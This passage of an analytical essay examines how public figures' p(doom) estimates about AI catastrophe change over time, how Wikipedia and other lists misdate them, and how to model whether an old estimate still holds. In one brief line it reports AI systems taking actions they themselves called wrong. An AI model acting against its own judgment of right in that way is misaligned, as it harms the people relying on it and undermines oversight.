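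variance of the change over two years = 2*R* + 2*N*

Real revisions accumulate, but the noise comes only from the first and last answers in each comparison, so subtracting the first line from the second leaves *R*. Suppose the typical change in a panel were 8.7 percentage points after one year and 10 after two. The variances would be about 75 and 100, which gives *R* = 25 and *N* = 25. The typical real revision would then be 5 points a year, and the typical error in each answer would also be 5 points. Someone who had seen only the first two rounds would have estimated the typical revision at 8.7 points, even though two thirds of the variance was noise.

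The 2026 results from the institute's panel compare only two rounds, so nobody can tell how many of the 26% who moved by more than a point had really changed their minds. Noise could be considerable, because many panelists are unsure where on the scale AI will end up. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in the panel's answers comes from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts, and the rest from disagreement between experts. Being uncertain doesn't mean that a person's view is changing, but someone who finds Levels 7, 8 and 9 all plausible could easily divide the probability between them differently the next time. If the institute asks the same people the same question a third time, it will be able to estimate how much of the movement was real.

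## How have named public figures changed their estimates?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, people answered a fixed question on known dates. Public figures answer whatever an interviewer asks, so two of their numbers may differ because of the question or the reporting. Identical numbers also need checking, because people can keep repeating a familiar figure after their view has changed.

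### Hinton's steady number

Hinton gives so many interviews that his record is unusually full.

| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "about half" | people have to confront AI that is trying to take over, 5 to 20 years later |
| Mid-June 2024 | "50-50" | AI becomes more intelligent than people within 20 years |
| Late June 2024 | above 50%, and 10–20% | the existential threat; no horizon |
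| December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction within 30 years |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control away from people; no horizon |
| July 2025 | 20%, "more or less" | a catastrophe for humanity within 20 years |
| August 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction; no horizon |
| September 2026 | 10% | AI kills everyone, apparently within about ten years |

The late June figures come from a question session with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Hinton said he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%", but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is less. He said 10–20% was a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know". He gave both numbers in the same answer, so he had not moved from one to the other. JLW Newsletter (2026) nevertheless describes a "shift from 50% to 15%" and suggests that Hinton had come to think the field was responding to the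 warnings. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI extinction, gives the higher figure as Hinton's personal estimate. A reader who found that page and then the August 2026 interview might also conclude that he had become much less worried.

Which of the two numbers he believes depends on how much he trusts the people he disagrees with. If he thinks they are probably seeing something he has missed, then 10–20% is what he believes, all things considered. If he is only being polite, he believes the higher number and reports the lower one. His explanation fits either reading, and a question about whether his estimate is above 30% would resolve differently under each.

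Hinton has also used 50% for other things. *‘Pipe Dreams’ … the future of work*, by polymathmind, quotes him giving that probability to people having to confront a takeover attempt, which they might survive. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), the even odds are for AI overtaking human intelligence, which need not harm anyone. He told The Spectator that somebody with two alternatives and very little understanding "should say 50 per cent", an idea he loosely credited to Blaise Pascal. On that reasoning, 50% is a person's starting estimate before they have learned anything.

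In June, Hinton put the chance that AI more intelligent than people arrives within 20 years at 50%, and the chance of catastrophe above 50%. If AI can threaten humanity's existence only once it is more intelligent than people, the chance of catastrophe within 20 years can't be higher than 50%. So the higher figure must cover a longer period or assume that such AI arrives. Hinton didn't specify either.

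In December 2024 a BBC radio presenter reminded Hinton that he had once given a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, and asked whether this had changed. "Not really, 10 to 20," he said. When the presenter pointed out that this was higher, Hinton answered, "If anything". An article covering the exchange was headlined *'Godfather of AI' Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), and Milmo's headline in the *Guardian* also described him as shortening the odds. But Hinton had already said 10–20% in June, and in March Musk had told a conference audience that he probably agreed with Hinton on "10% or 20%". The reported increase came from comparing Hinton's answer with an older figure that the presenter had chosen.

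Interviewers have also supplied the number. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson suggests that Hinton sees a 20% risk of "something catastrophic" within 20 years, and Hinton replies, "More or less, yes." Moments later he agrees to a 20% chance that AI "devours all of us", which is a much worse outcome. The summary above the transcript describes Hinton as "estimating" 20%, but he agreed to Thompson's number, which is weaker evidence of a precise credence than volunteering one.

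Hinton's view of the timing, however, has clearly changed. According to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. He gave no reason then. In a November interview on American television, which 凤凰网 translated, he said his view had changed because people inside the large technology companies had told him that they feared superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that nobody knew how to control it.

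If the 10% Hinton gave in September was for the next decade, he has applied the same number to a third of the period he used in December 2024, which roughly triples the yearly risk. But he might simply believe that superintelligence carries a 10–20% chance of killing everyone whenever it comes, in which case his estimate should stay the same as the date approaches. A resolver could treat his old number as current for a question with no deadline, but would run a real risk of being wrong on a question about extinction by 2035.

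Hinton's estimate has not risen from 10–20%, which is a little surprising. He said in 2024 that it reflected the opinions of people he knew, and by late 2026 he was describing some of those people as very worried. Either more hopeful acquaintances balanced them or he hadn't redone the calculation. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Hinton explained the figure by saying that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That argument applies equally at 15%, so he may have seen no need to recalculate.

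### How Liam Robins got from 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a writer, is one of the few people who have published enough of their reasoning for others to see why their estimate changed. In 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI doom, in a live event and afterwards published a p(doom) of 3.38%. He raised it to 17.42% in August 2026.

Both estimates start from Shapira's list of 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", "AI won't be a physical threat" and "Unaligned ASI will spare us". Robins assigned probabilities to the claims and multiplied the results to get what he called his inside view, which came to about 37.5% in 2025. That seemed far too high to him. He reduced it because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters saw much less risk, and AI developers and government officials, who presumably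 knew the most, didn't seem alarmed.

| | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside view of doom | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Humanity comes close to doom but avoids it | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Humanity avoids doom by a wide margin | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Weight on superforecasters | 80% | 60% |
| Final p(doom) | 3.38% | 17.42% |

A year of rapid progress had made him more confident that AGI was coming. He had also become more doubtful that intelligence leads to moral goodness, since AI systems had taken actions that they themselves described as wrong. But he was more hopeful that people could detect and stop a rogue AI, because several alarming incidents had got the attention of companies and governments without being catastrophic. He now put that chance at 30%. These changes partly offset each other, and together they added less than five percentage points to his inside-view estimate.

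The final number rose by 14 points, mostly because Robins had stopped trusting his earlier adjustments. He decided that Nobel laureates and leading researchers don't belong in the same category as doomsday cults, and that the silence of insiders had never been good evidence of safety (many of them were no longer silent anyway). He continued to defer to superforecasters, but less. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it had succeeded. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so Robins combined the two views like this:

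0.88% + 0.4 × (42.22% − 0.88%) = 17.42%

If Robins had put his old inside view of 37.5% into the new formula, it would have given 15.5%, so his higher inside view accounts for only about 2 points of the 14-point increase. His 2025 adjustments had divided the odds of doom by about 17, and the same discount applied to his new inside view would have given a p(doom) of about 4%. Robins agrees that new evidence accounted for the smaller part of the change, although the division isn't perfectly clean, because he had also learned something during the year about how far to trust insiders and superforecasters.

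His own account confirms that this was a real change of belief. But a resolver who had read the 2025 article closely and followed a year of AI news would probably have guessed 4% or 5%, and so would have wrongly resolved a question about whether his estimate was above 10%. Hinton's p(doom) would jump in a similar way, from 10–20% to more than 50%, if he stopped allowing for other people's opinions, even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

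Robins's 0.88% is the probability of a different event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The difference hardly matters here because the number is so small. Someone who deferred to a group with higher estimates would have to be more careful about mixing definitions.

### Carlsmith, Hendrycks and Mowshowitz

Joe Carlsmith's first revision is easier to interpret than almost any other. In April 2021 he released a long report on the risk that AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He broke this into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

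1. it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI (65%);
2. people have strong incentives to build it (80%);
3. building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (40%);
4. some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%);
5. this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%);
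6. that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report's abstract saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The event and the deadline were the same, so his belief had changed. He didn't say in the note which step had changed, so it is hard to guess from it how he would respond to later news. In November 2025, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic, he described the probability of AI destroying humanity's future as "double-digit". That is consistent with his 2022 estimate, but it would also be consistent with 40%.

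Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, changed his estimate much more. His p(doom) was above 80% by December 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. If someone updates perfectly, an estimate of 20% has at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 80%. In a 2023 paper on natural selection and AI, Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and armies would favor selfish AI systems over considerate ones. This may be why his estimate rose, but the paper isn't presented as an explanation of the number.

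Hendrycks gave the 20% figure for 2021 after the rise, and people's memories of their old probabilities are unreliable. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. If Hendrycks's memory worked the same way, his 2021 estimate might have been lower than 20%. The direction of his change is hardly in doubt, but the starting point is less certain than if he had stated it in 2021.

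JLW Newsletter described Hendrycks's higher number as "a move that should give everyone pause" more than two years after he gave it. A reader could easily have thought the number was new.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a p(doom) of 70% in September 2025, on a podcast episode whose title also mentions "longer timelines". This single estimate doesn't show whether his p(doom) had risen or fallen. Longer timelines could lower it by leaving more time to prepare, but it might not fall if he thinks the people in charge would waste that time, or if his estimate has no deadline.

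### Bengio, Amodei and Musk

Yoshua Bengio explained in July 2023 how he had arrived at 20%, and he hasn't given a clear replacement for that estimate. As quoted on Manifold, he started with a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. He thought the chance of holding off such attacks was good, but put it at "maybe 50 per cent".

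With the middle step at exactly 50%, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To get 20%, it has to be 80%:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%

Only the first of these steps has a deadline, so the calculation leaves out any danger from human-level AI that arrives after 2033. Bengio's total for the whole future should therefore have been higher than 20%. The estimate is also sensitive to AI progress. If he became certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2033 and changed nothing else, his p(doom) would double to 40%, the same figure the few traders in his market expected.

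Whether Bengio has changed his estimate is unknown. He said in 2023 that even a 0.1% chance of doom would be enough for him to devote the rest of his life to preventing it. That figure was hypothetical, and recording it as his estimate would falsely suggest that his estimate had changed. Constantin reports that in October 2026 he and Hinton joined hundreds of scientists in asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack. His signature is good evidence that he still takes the danger seriously, but someone who put the chance of doom at 5% could also have signed the letter.

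In October 2023, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that there was a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, including through people misusing AI as well as AI going wrong by itself. In September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The later estimate is 7.5 points above the middle of the earlier range but equal to the top of it. His descriptions of the outcome are similar enough that the simplest explanation is that his estimate didn't change, though a small change in either direction is possible.

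Musk's estimate stayed at 10–20% from the March 2024 conference to his conversation with Senator Cruz a year later, although he sometimes mentions only the 20%. His time horizon changed, or at least became clearer, because in 2024 he spoke of AI ending humanity without saying when, while in 2025 he was discussing the next 5 to 10 years.

Musk and Hinton have also cited each other. In 2024, Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Hinton as being "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10–20%. In the same interview, Hinton called the number a wild guess and was much more confident that the risk lay between 1% and 99%. Their agreement makes the two estimates look better supported than they are, and may also make them more stable, since each man can repeat a number the other has endorsed.

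### Changes without numbers, and numbers without changes

A person can also seem to change their view without giving two numbers. In August 2026 Jensen Huang said that AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. In September he put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presented this as a hardening of his position. But the August remark contained no probability, and a person can believe that a company should slow down when it loses control of its products without expecting the world to end. Later in September Huang told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that labs that lack control shouldn't ship. He evidently saw no conflict between the two positions, so there is little reason to think his belief had changed.

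Paul Christiano's view has probably changed, although it is unclear by how much. In April 2023 he gave separate probabilities for outcomes that other people combine, with close to 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% each for an AI takeover and for most people dying. In September 2026 he wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The word "now" suggests that his view of the timing changed. His 2023 probabilities applied from the day someone builds powerful AI, whenever that might be, so he could expect that day much sooner and still stand by all of them.

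Some people say directly that their estimate has barely changed. The developer of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, known only as 15, wrote on 9 September 2026 that their p(doom) was below 1% and hadn't changed much, which was enough to establish that the estimate was current. They were impressed that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, but didn't accept the alarm that followed. A day later they explained that they meant human extinction by 2100, which made it possible to compare their estimate with other people's.

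Repeating a number can even require a change of belief. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and was saying so again in 2023, as polymathmind mentions. If he had thought in 2011 that each year carried the same chance of AGI, then after 12 years without it, the chance for the remaining five would have been

1 − 0.5^(5/17) ≈ 18%

Legg's two identical statements are consistent with two explanations. He may have become much more optimistic about the pace of progress, which put his estimate at 50% in 2023. Or he may have always expected AGI to come near the end of the period, in which case his estimate could have stayed close to 50% throughout.

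### A reversal between two statements

In April 2026 a forecaster published a chart of how well-known people had changed their predictions of when AGI would arrive. It includes only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025 most of those who revised their dates moved them later. They included Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had co-written the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier, including the chart's author.

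Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* also describes the mood in late 2025, drawing on interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety. Some were relieved that AGI seemed further away than they had thought. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish.

Suppose someone's best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2028 in early 2025, 2031 in late 2025, and 2028 again in April 2026. A resolver who had only the first and last statements would see no change, even though the person had moved their estimate by three years twice.

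The same can happen with a p(doom) that has a deadline. If during 2025 a researcher halved her probability of AGI by 2030, then restored it by April 2026, her p(doom) by 2030 might go from 12% to 6% and back. Her early 2025 estimate would have been double what she believed in December, but would have matched what she believed in April. An estimate doesn't always reflect a person's current belief less accurately as it gets older.

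The chart can't establish how often this happens. Its author aimed to include only forecasts of when AI could do most purely intellectual work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but applied this loosely, so a forecast about a "superhuman coder" could appear alongside one about automating 99% of remote work. Some people used different definitions at different times, which may account for part of the apparent change in their estimates. The author also had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges because people had expressed them in different ways.

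The dates are also approximate, because the author rounded every forecast to one of four points: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025, and April 2026. A forecast from August 2025 counts as "late 2025". Two people who changed their forecasts five months apart can appear to have moved together, and someone who changed their mind twice between two points may show only one change or none. The general turn from later to earlier dates is probably real, since so many people made it, but the chart is a poor source for what any one of them believed in a particular month.

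### Whose changes are on record

A collection of public statements will usually overrepresent people who changed their minds. Robins wrote his 2026 article because his estimate had changed, and he might not have written anything if it had still been 3.38%. When the political streamer Destiny debated Shapira in February 2026, he gave a final p(doom) of 5%, and the episode's title mentioned the increase. Journalists also prefer to report changes, as the headlines about Hinton's "Not really" show.

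The effect can be large. Suppose 100 people have each given a p(doom), and 30 of them change their minds during the next year. Of those 30, 40% mention the change in public, while only 10% of the other 70 say that their number is the same.

| | Changed | Didn't change | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke again | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| Stayed silent | 18 | 63 | 22% |
| Everyone | 30 | 70 | 30% |

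A researcher who studied only the people who spoke again would conclude that most estimates go out of date within a year, when the true rate is half as high. People who stayed silent would be slightly more likely than average to have kept their estimate. The percentages behind this example are invented, and the pattern could easily be reversed for some people. For example, an executive who has become more frightened of the company's own product has good reasons to say nothing.

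Major news or a misunderstanding can prompt people to state their estimates publicly even when their views haven't changed. The September 2026 resignation at Anthropic led reporters to ask Hinton and others for their estimates, and Chivers reported on several people who stood by their warnings. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten after someone misinterpreted his views. In it, he gave a 50% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He was correcting the record, so the post isn't evidence that he had recently changed his mind.

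Frequent interviews can also make a person's belief look less steady than it is. If Hinton's answers vary a little from day to day, ten interviews will show more apparent changes than two, even if his belief is steadier than Bengio's. But interviewers who remind him of his last number probably keep his answers close to it. The BBC presenter did this in 2024 and Thompson did it in 2025, and both times Hinton gave roughly the number he had just heard. He might have answered differently if they had asked for his estimate without mentioning the earlier one.

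## How reliable are the public lists of p(doom) estimates?

Someone looking up a public figure's p(doom) will probably start with Wikipedia, whose article on the term has a table of named people and their estimates. On 5 December 2026 the table listed 39 people, most of them researchers, executives and writers. It has a column for the date of each estimate, but some cells are blank.

| Year shown in the table | Number of people |
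|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 |
| 2025 | 11 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| No date | 9 |

Only the five entries from 2026 were less than a year old. A resolver who trusted the table and applied a one-year limit could therefore use only the numbers for 15, Hubinger, Destiny, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The nine people whose estimates have no date include Musk, Yudkowsky and Shear. Editors could date the estimates of at least six of them from articles and posts that Wikipedia has cited, all published between December 2023 and June 2024. Those dates would make the table more informative but wouldn't add anyone to the five.

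### What the dates refer to

A resolver needs the date each estimate was stated, but several dates in the table record something else. Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% is dated 23 May 2025. Legg gave it in written answers for the forum LessWrong in May 2011, and TIME also places that interview in 2011. The 2025 date is when a Wikipedia editor recorded opening the page. In December 2026, the estimate therefore looked 18 months old when it was 15 and a half years old.

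Legg's answer was also much less definite than "5–50%" suggests. The interviewer asked about the consequences of badly done AI, and Legg replied that a lot depended on definitions. On the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

The entry for the investor Marc Andreessen has the same fault on a smaller scale. The table dates his 0% to 19 June 2024, when an editor opened a *New Yorker* article published on 11 March. If a question closing in May 2025 had accepted only estimates less than a year old, his would have counted by the table's date but not by the article's.

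Wikipedia dates the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate to 8 October 2023, but the number comes from a table in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives a 1 in 10 risk from AI. Wikipedia's source is *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article in which a data scientist criticizes the book's probabilities. The researcher Michael Aird (2020) had entered Ord's estimate in a database of existential risk estimates by May 2020, so it was at least six and a half years old in December 2026, about twice the age that Wikipedia's date implies. Ord also warned readers that his numbers were meant "to show the right order of magnitude", so this one is a poor basis for settling a question with a threshold of 8% or 15%.

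Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is listed at 10–90%, dated 12 July 2023. That number comes from a Fast Company article published on 7 December 2023, according to Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023). Someone evidently swapped the day and the month. Dan Hendrycks's entry cites the same article and gives the correct date.

Amodei's entry in the Wikipedia table combines the number from one statement with the date of another. He gave a range of 10–25% in October 2023, and a copy of the article from about June 2025 cites sources from 2023 for it. By March 2026, editors had replaced those sources with an Axios report from September 2025, in which Amodei said 25%, but had kept the old range. The table now presents 10–25% as his estimate of 17 September 2025. If a question asked whether his p(doom) is above 20%, the 25% he gave that day would resolve it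 as Yes, but the range in the table wouldn't settle it because it includes values both above and below 20%.

A listed date can also make an estimate look older than it is. The table dates Hinton's 10–20% estimate to June 2024, so a resolver who applied a one-year limit and checked only Wikipedia would reject it, even though Hinton had reaffirmed it less than four months earlier.

### Numbers that changed without a new statement

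Other websites keep old copies of the Wikipedia article, which show how some of the entries have changed. The earliest is from about February 2025, and later ones are from June 2025, August 2025 and March 2026.

| Version | Bengio | Musk | Hinton | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About February 2025 | 20% | 10–20% | 10% to above 50% | not listed |
| About June 2025 | 50% | 10–30% | above 50% | above 50% |
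| August 2025 | 50% | 10–30% | 10–20%, and above 50% | not listed |
| March 2026 | 50% | 10–30% | 10–20%, and above 50% | above 0% |
| 5 December 2026 | 20% | 10–20% | 10–20%, and above 50% | above 0% |

Bengio's number in Wikipedia's table rose from 20% to 50% and later fell again, although every version relies on the same interview from July 2023. Bengio used 50% as one of the inputs to his 20% estimate, so an editor probably mistook the input for the result. A second copy from about March 2026 has the same error. If a question about whether Bengio's p(doom) was above 30% had relied on the table, it would have resolved No in February 2025, Yes from June 2025 to at least March 2026, and No again in December 2026. The error may also have influenced forecasters. In September 2025, bets on Manifold implied that Bengio's next number would be about 40%, and anyone who checked Wikipedia then would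 probably have found 50%.

Musk's upper figure also changed from 20% to 30% and back, although the cited source was always the same March 2024 news article, whose headline gives 20%.

The June 2025 entry for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "above 50%". It came from a 2016 CNN article that quoted his remark from the previous autumn that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and an editor turned "most likely" into a number. Business Insider quotes more of the remark, including "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", and notes that Altman may have been joking. Editors had removed the entry by August. The March 2026 version lists "above 0%", based on an October 2025 interview in which, according to the footnote, Altman described the risk as "Big enough to take seriously." Both numbers are editors' readings of his words, and the second is compatible with anything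 from a fraction of 1% to near certainty, so the two entries don't show that he became less worried.

The entry for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, changed from 50% in March 2026 to 10–90% by December. Editors had replaced its source, a 2024 magazine article, with an essay Karnofsky wrote in August 2022. In the essay, he imagined that transformative AI would arrive very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who then put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which estimates he found overconfident, so his own could have been 15% or 85%.

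Ranges in the table can therefore mean different things. Hinton gave his range himself, but the one for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks doom is almost inevitable, combines two separate statements from 2024. It runs from 99.9% to 99.999999%, and the chance of survival is 100,000 times greater at the lower end. A 0% entry can also be misleading. In 2025 the table gave 0% for Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, with a footnote explaining that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. The figure meant that he wouldn't call extinction a catastrophe, so it didn't show how likely he thought extinction was.

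Some of the changes did follow new statements. Editors raised the entry for Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, from 10% to 12% after he took part in a debate in August 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's entry went from 60%, given in an August 2023 interview, to 70% in September 2025, so his estimate had probably risen. But editors replaced the old number with the new one, so the current table doesn't show that he once said 60%.

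Wikipedia's table has improved considerably. None of the copies up to March 2026 has a date column. When editors added one, they had to find dates for entries that were sometimes years old, which may be why they gave a few entries the date on which someone had opened the source. Footnotes explained 5 of the entries in March and 13 by December. Hubinger's entry is now close to ideal. It has the date of his post, even though its source is a news report from the day after, and the footnote says that the estimate covers human extinction within ten years of 2026.

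### Other lists

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. The group links each percentage to its source so that readers can check it, and warns that people define doom differently and often don't give a time horizon. It also ranks the estimates alongside other dangers, such as weekly BASE jumping for a year or pulling the trigger ten times in Russian roulette (about an 84% chance of death if the player spins the cylinder before each pull).

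PauseAI gives years for some of the surveys on its list but not for individuals' estimates. It still describes Lina Khan as head of the US Federal Trade Commission and LeCun as working at Meta, although both have since left. An outdated job title suggests that nobody has reviewed the entry for some time, but readers can't tell from it when the person gave the estimate. The note on Hinton says that he "recently" called the chance of a good outcome "Kinda 50-50", so readers can't tell how long ago that was. An older version of PauseAI's page described Hinton's estimate as the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI is unregulated, and another version described it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years.

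The page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It gives the year and the speaker's own words for each person. It correctly dates Legg's estimate to 2011. For Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, it also includes the interviewer's question, which asked about her own chance of dying from AI before 2100. Krakovna answered that "off the top of my head" it was perhaps 20%. A table that printed only "Krakovna, 20%" would leave out how casual the answer was and that it was about one person's death.

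Aird's database of existential risk estimates is even more careful. For each estimate, Aird recorded who made it and in which year, what exactly they were estimating, the source, and whether Aird had properly read that source. Conditional estimates are on a separate sheet. A notes column includes people's doubts about their own numbers. For instance, next to Paul Christiano's 2019 estimate of about 10%, Aird quotes him as saying, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

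At the top of the file, Aird warns that it is often hard to be sure what a person was estimating, that estimates in the same category may cover different outcomes and periods, and that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers. The one weakness in the dating is that a single column gives the year an estimate was "made/published", and those years can differ.

Despite these warnings, one copy of the database has extra columns, apparently added by a later user, that convert estimates of total risk into yearly rates and average them to a risk of about 18% per century. The average mixes estimates of human extinction with estimates of the collapse of present civilization, from sources published between 1996 and 2020. A 2008 conference survey also has a rating ten times as high as that of Ord's book.

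AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database and adds a column headed "Most Recent?". It keeps old estimates next to newer ones, so readers can find both of Carlsmith's. The page describes its numbers as "glimpses of their thinking at that moment". It has the clearest warning of any of these lists that an estimate may no longer be current.

But the page dates from December 2023, and a "Yes" in that column means only that its editors knew of no newer estimate at the time. Aaronson has a "Yes" beside 2%, although Wikipedia now lists 5–50% for him from October 2026. He may not have changed his mind by that much, or at all, because the 2% was for the generative AI race playing a central part in human extinction, while the newer range covers any scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes.

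At least one "Yes" may have been wrong from the start. AI Impacts marks AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's 5% estimate from 2020 as his latest, but Aird had noted by May of that year that Shah seemed to have moved to about 9%. A "No" is ambiguous, because the editors used it both for old estimates and for conditional ones. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, gave three estimates in one 2019 conversation, for different amounts of safety work, and only the middle one is marked "Yes".

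### How undated numbers spread

In *P(doom)*, a blog post of 12 September, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes looking up the term on Wikipedia after Hubinger's post went viral. Ronacher reports that Amodei's probability of "something bad happening seems to be between 10-25%". The present tense makes a range from 2023 sound like Amodei's view in September 2026, and "something bad" covers much more than a civilization-scale catastrophe.

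Four days later, Shendruk published a short table headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", with undated numbers for Altman, Amodei, Musk, Hendrycks and Yudkowsky. Shendruk doesn't name a source, but the numbers match the March copy of Wikipedia's table, including the 10–30% for Musk, and several job descriptions are nearly identical. Hendrycks's "above 80%" was almost three years old by then, but a reader could easily take the table as what these people believed in September 2026.

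Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a page on a website about global risks, recommends the PauseAI and Wikipedia lists for further references. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on AI and extinction, advises readers to compare its numbers with caution because conditions, time horizons and definitions vary, but it doesn't mention that the estimates may also come from different years.

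Wikipedia's entry for LeCun shows how hard it can be to trace an estimate back to what the person actually said. It gives his estimate as "below 0.01%" and dates it 7 April 2024, the day its source, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, appeared. TechRadar likely took the number from PauseAI's list. Both describe LeCun in almost the same words, as one of the "three godfathers of AI" who works at Meta, and Yampolskiy had linked to the list on X the month before, when he announced the 99.999999% estimate that the article is about. If TechRadar did use that list, Wikipedia's link leads only to a summary of another list.

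The 0.01% listed for LeCun may not be his own estimate. Wikipedia and PauseAI both add that he considers doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, a comparison he could make without giving a number. In his book, Ord puts the risk of extinction by asteroid at one in a million over the next century, and 0.01% is a hundred times higher than that. Somebody may have chosen 0.01% because they needed a small number to put in a table.

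## How likely is it that an old number is still held?

A resolver who finds a two-year-old estimate and nothing newer needs the chance that its author still holds it. That depends on how often people revise their estimates and on how often the public learns of a revision. A simple model combines the two, using three quantities:

- *t* is the number of years since the statement date.
- *r* is the rate at which people revise, in revisions per year.
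- *a* is the probability that a revision becomes public, so that a resolver who searches will find it.

Assume for now that a revision is equally likely at any time. In a short period of *h* years, a person revises with probability of about *rh* and keeps the number with probability 1 − *rh*. The chance that she keeps it through all *t*/*h* periods is (1 − *rh*)^(*t*/*h*). As the periods get shorter, this approaches

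*S* = e^(−*rt*)

where e is about 2.718. *S* is the chance that the number has survived, before the resolver takes the lack of news into account.

A resolver can find no revision for either of two reasons. The person may never have revised, which has probability *S*, or she may have revised without the public learning of it, which has probability (1 − *S*)(1 − *a*). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the number still stands is the share of the total that comes from people who never revised:

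P(number still stands, given no revision found) = *S* / (*S* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *a*))

Nobody has measured *r* for p(doom). As an illustration, 26% of people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed their answers noticeably in nine months. If we treat the other 74% as unchanged, then e^(−0.75*r*) = 0.74, and *r* is about 0.4 per year. The panel was answering a question about AI's effect on society, and some of the changes were probably noise, so the true rate for p(doom) could be much higher or lower.

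With *r* = 0.4 and *t* = 2, *S* is e^(−0.8), or 0.449. If half of all revisions become public and none has appeared, the chance that the person still holds the number is 0.449/(0.449 + 0.551 × 0.5), or 62%.

| Age of the estimate | No revisions announced | Half announced | Nine in ten announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 year | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 years | 45% | 62% | 89% |
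| 3 years | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 5 years | 14% | 24% | 61% |

If an estimate's useful life ends when the chance that it is still held falls to 50%, it lasts about 1.7 years in the first column, 2.7 in the second and 6 in the third. These figures depend heavily on *r*. If *r* were 0.8, the two-year row would be 20%, 34% and 72%.

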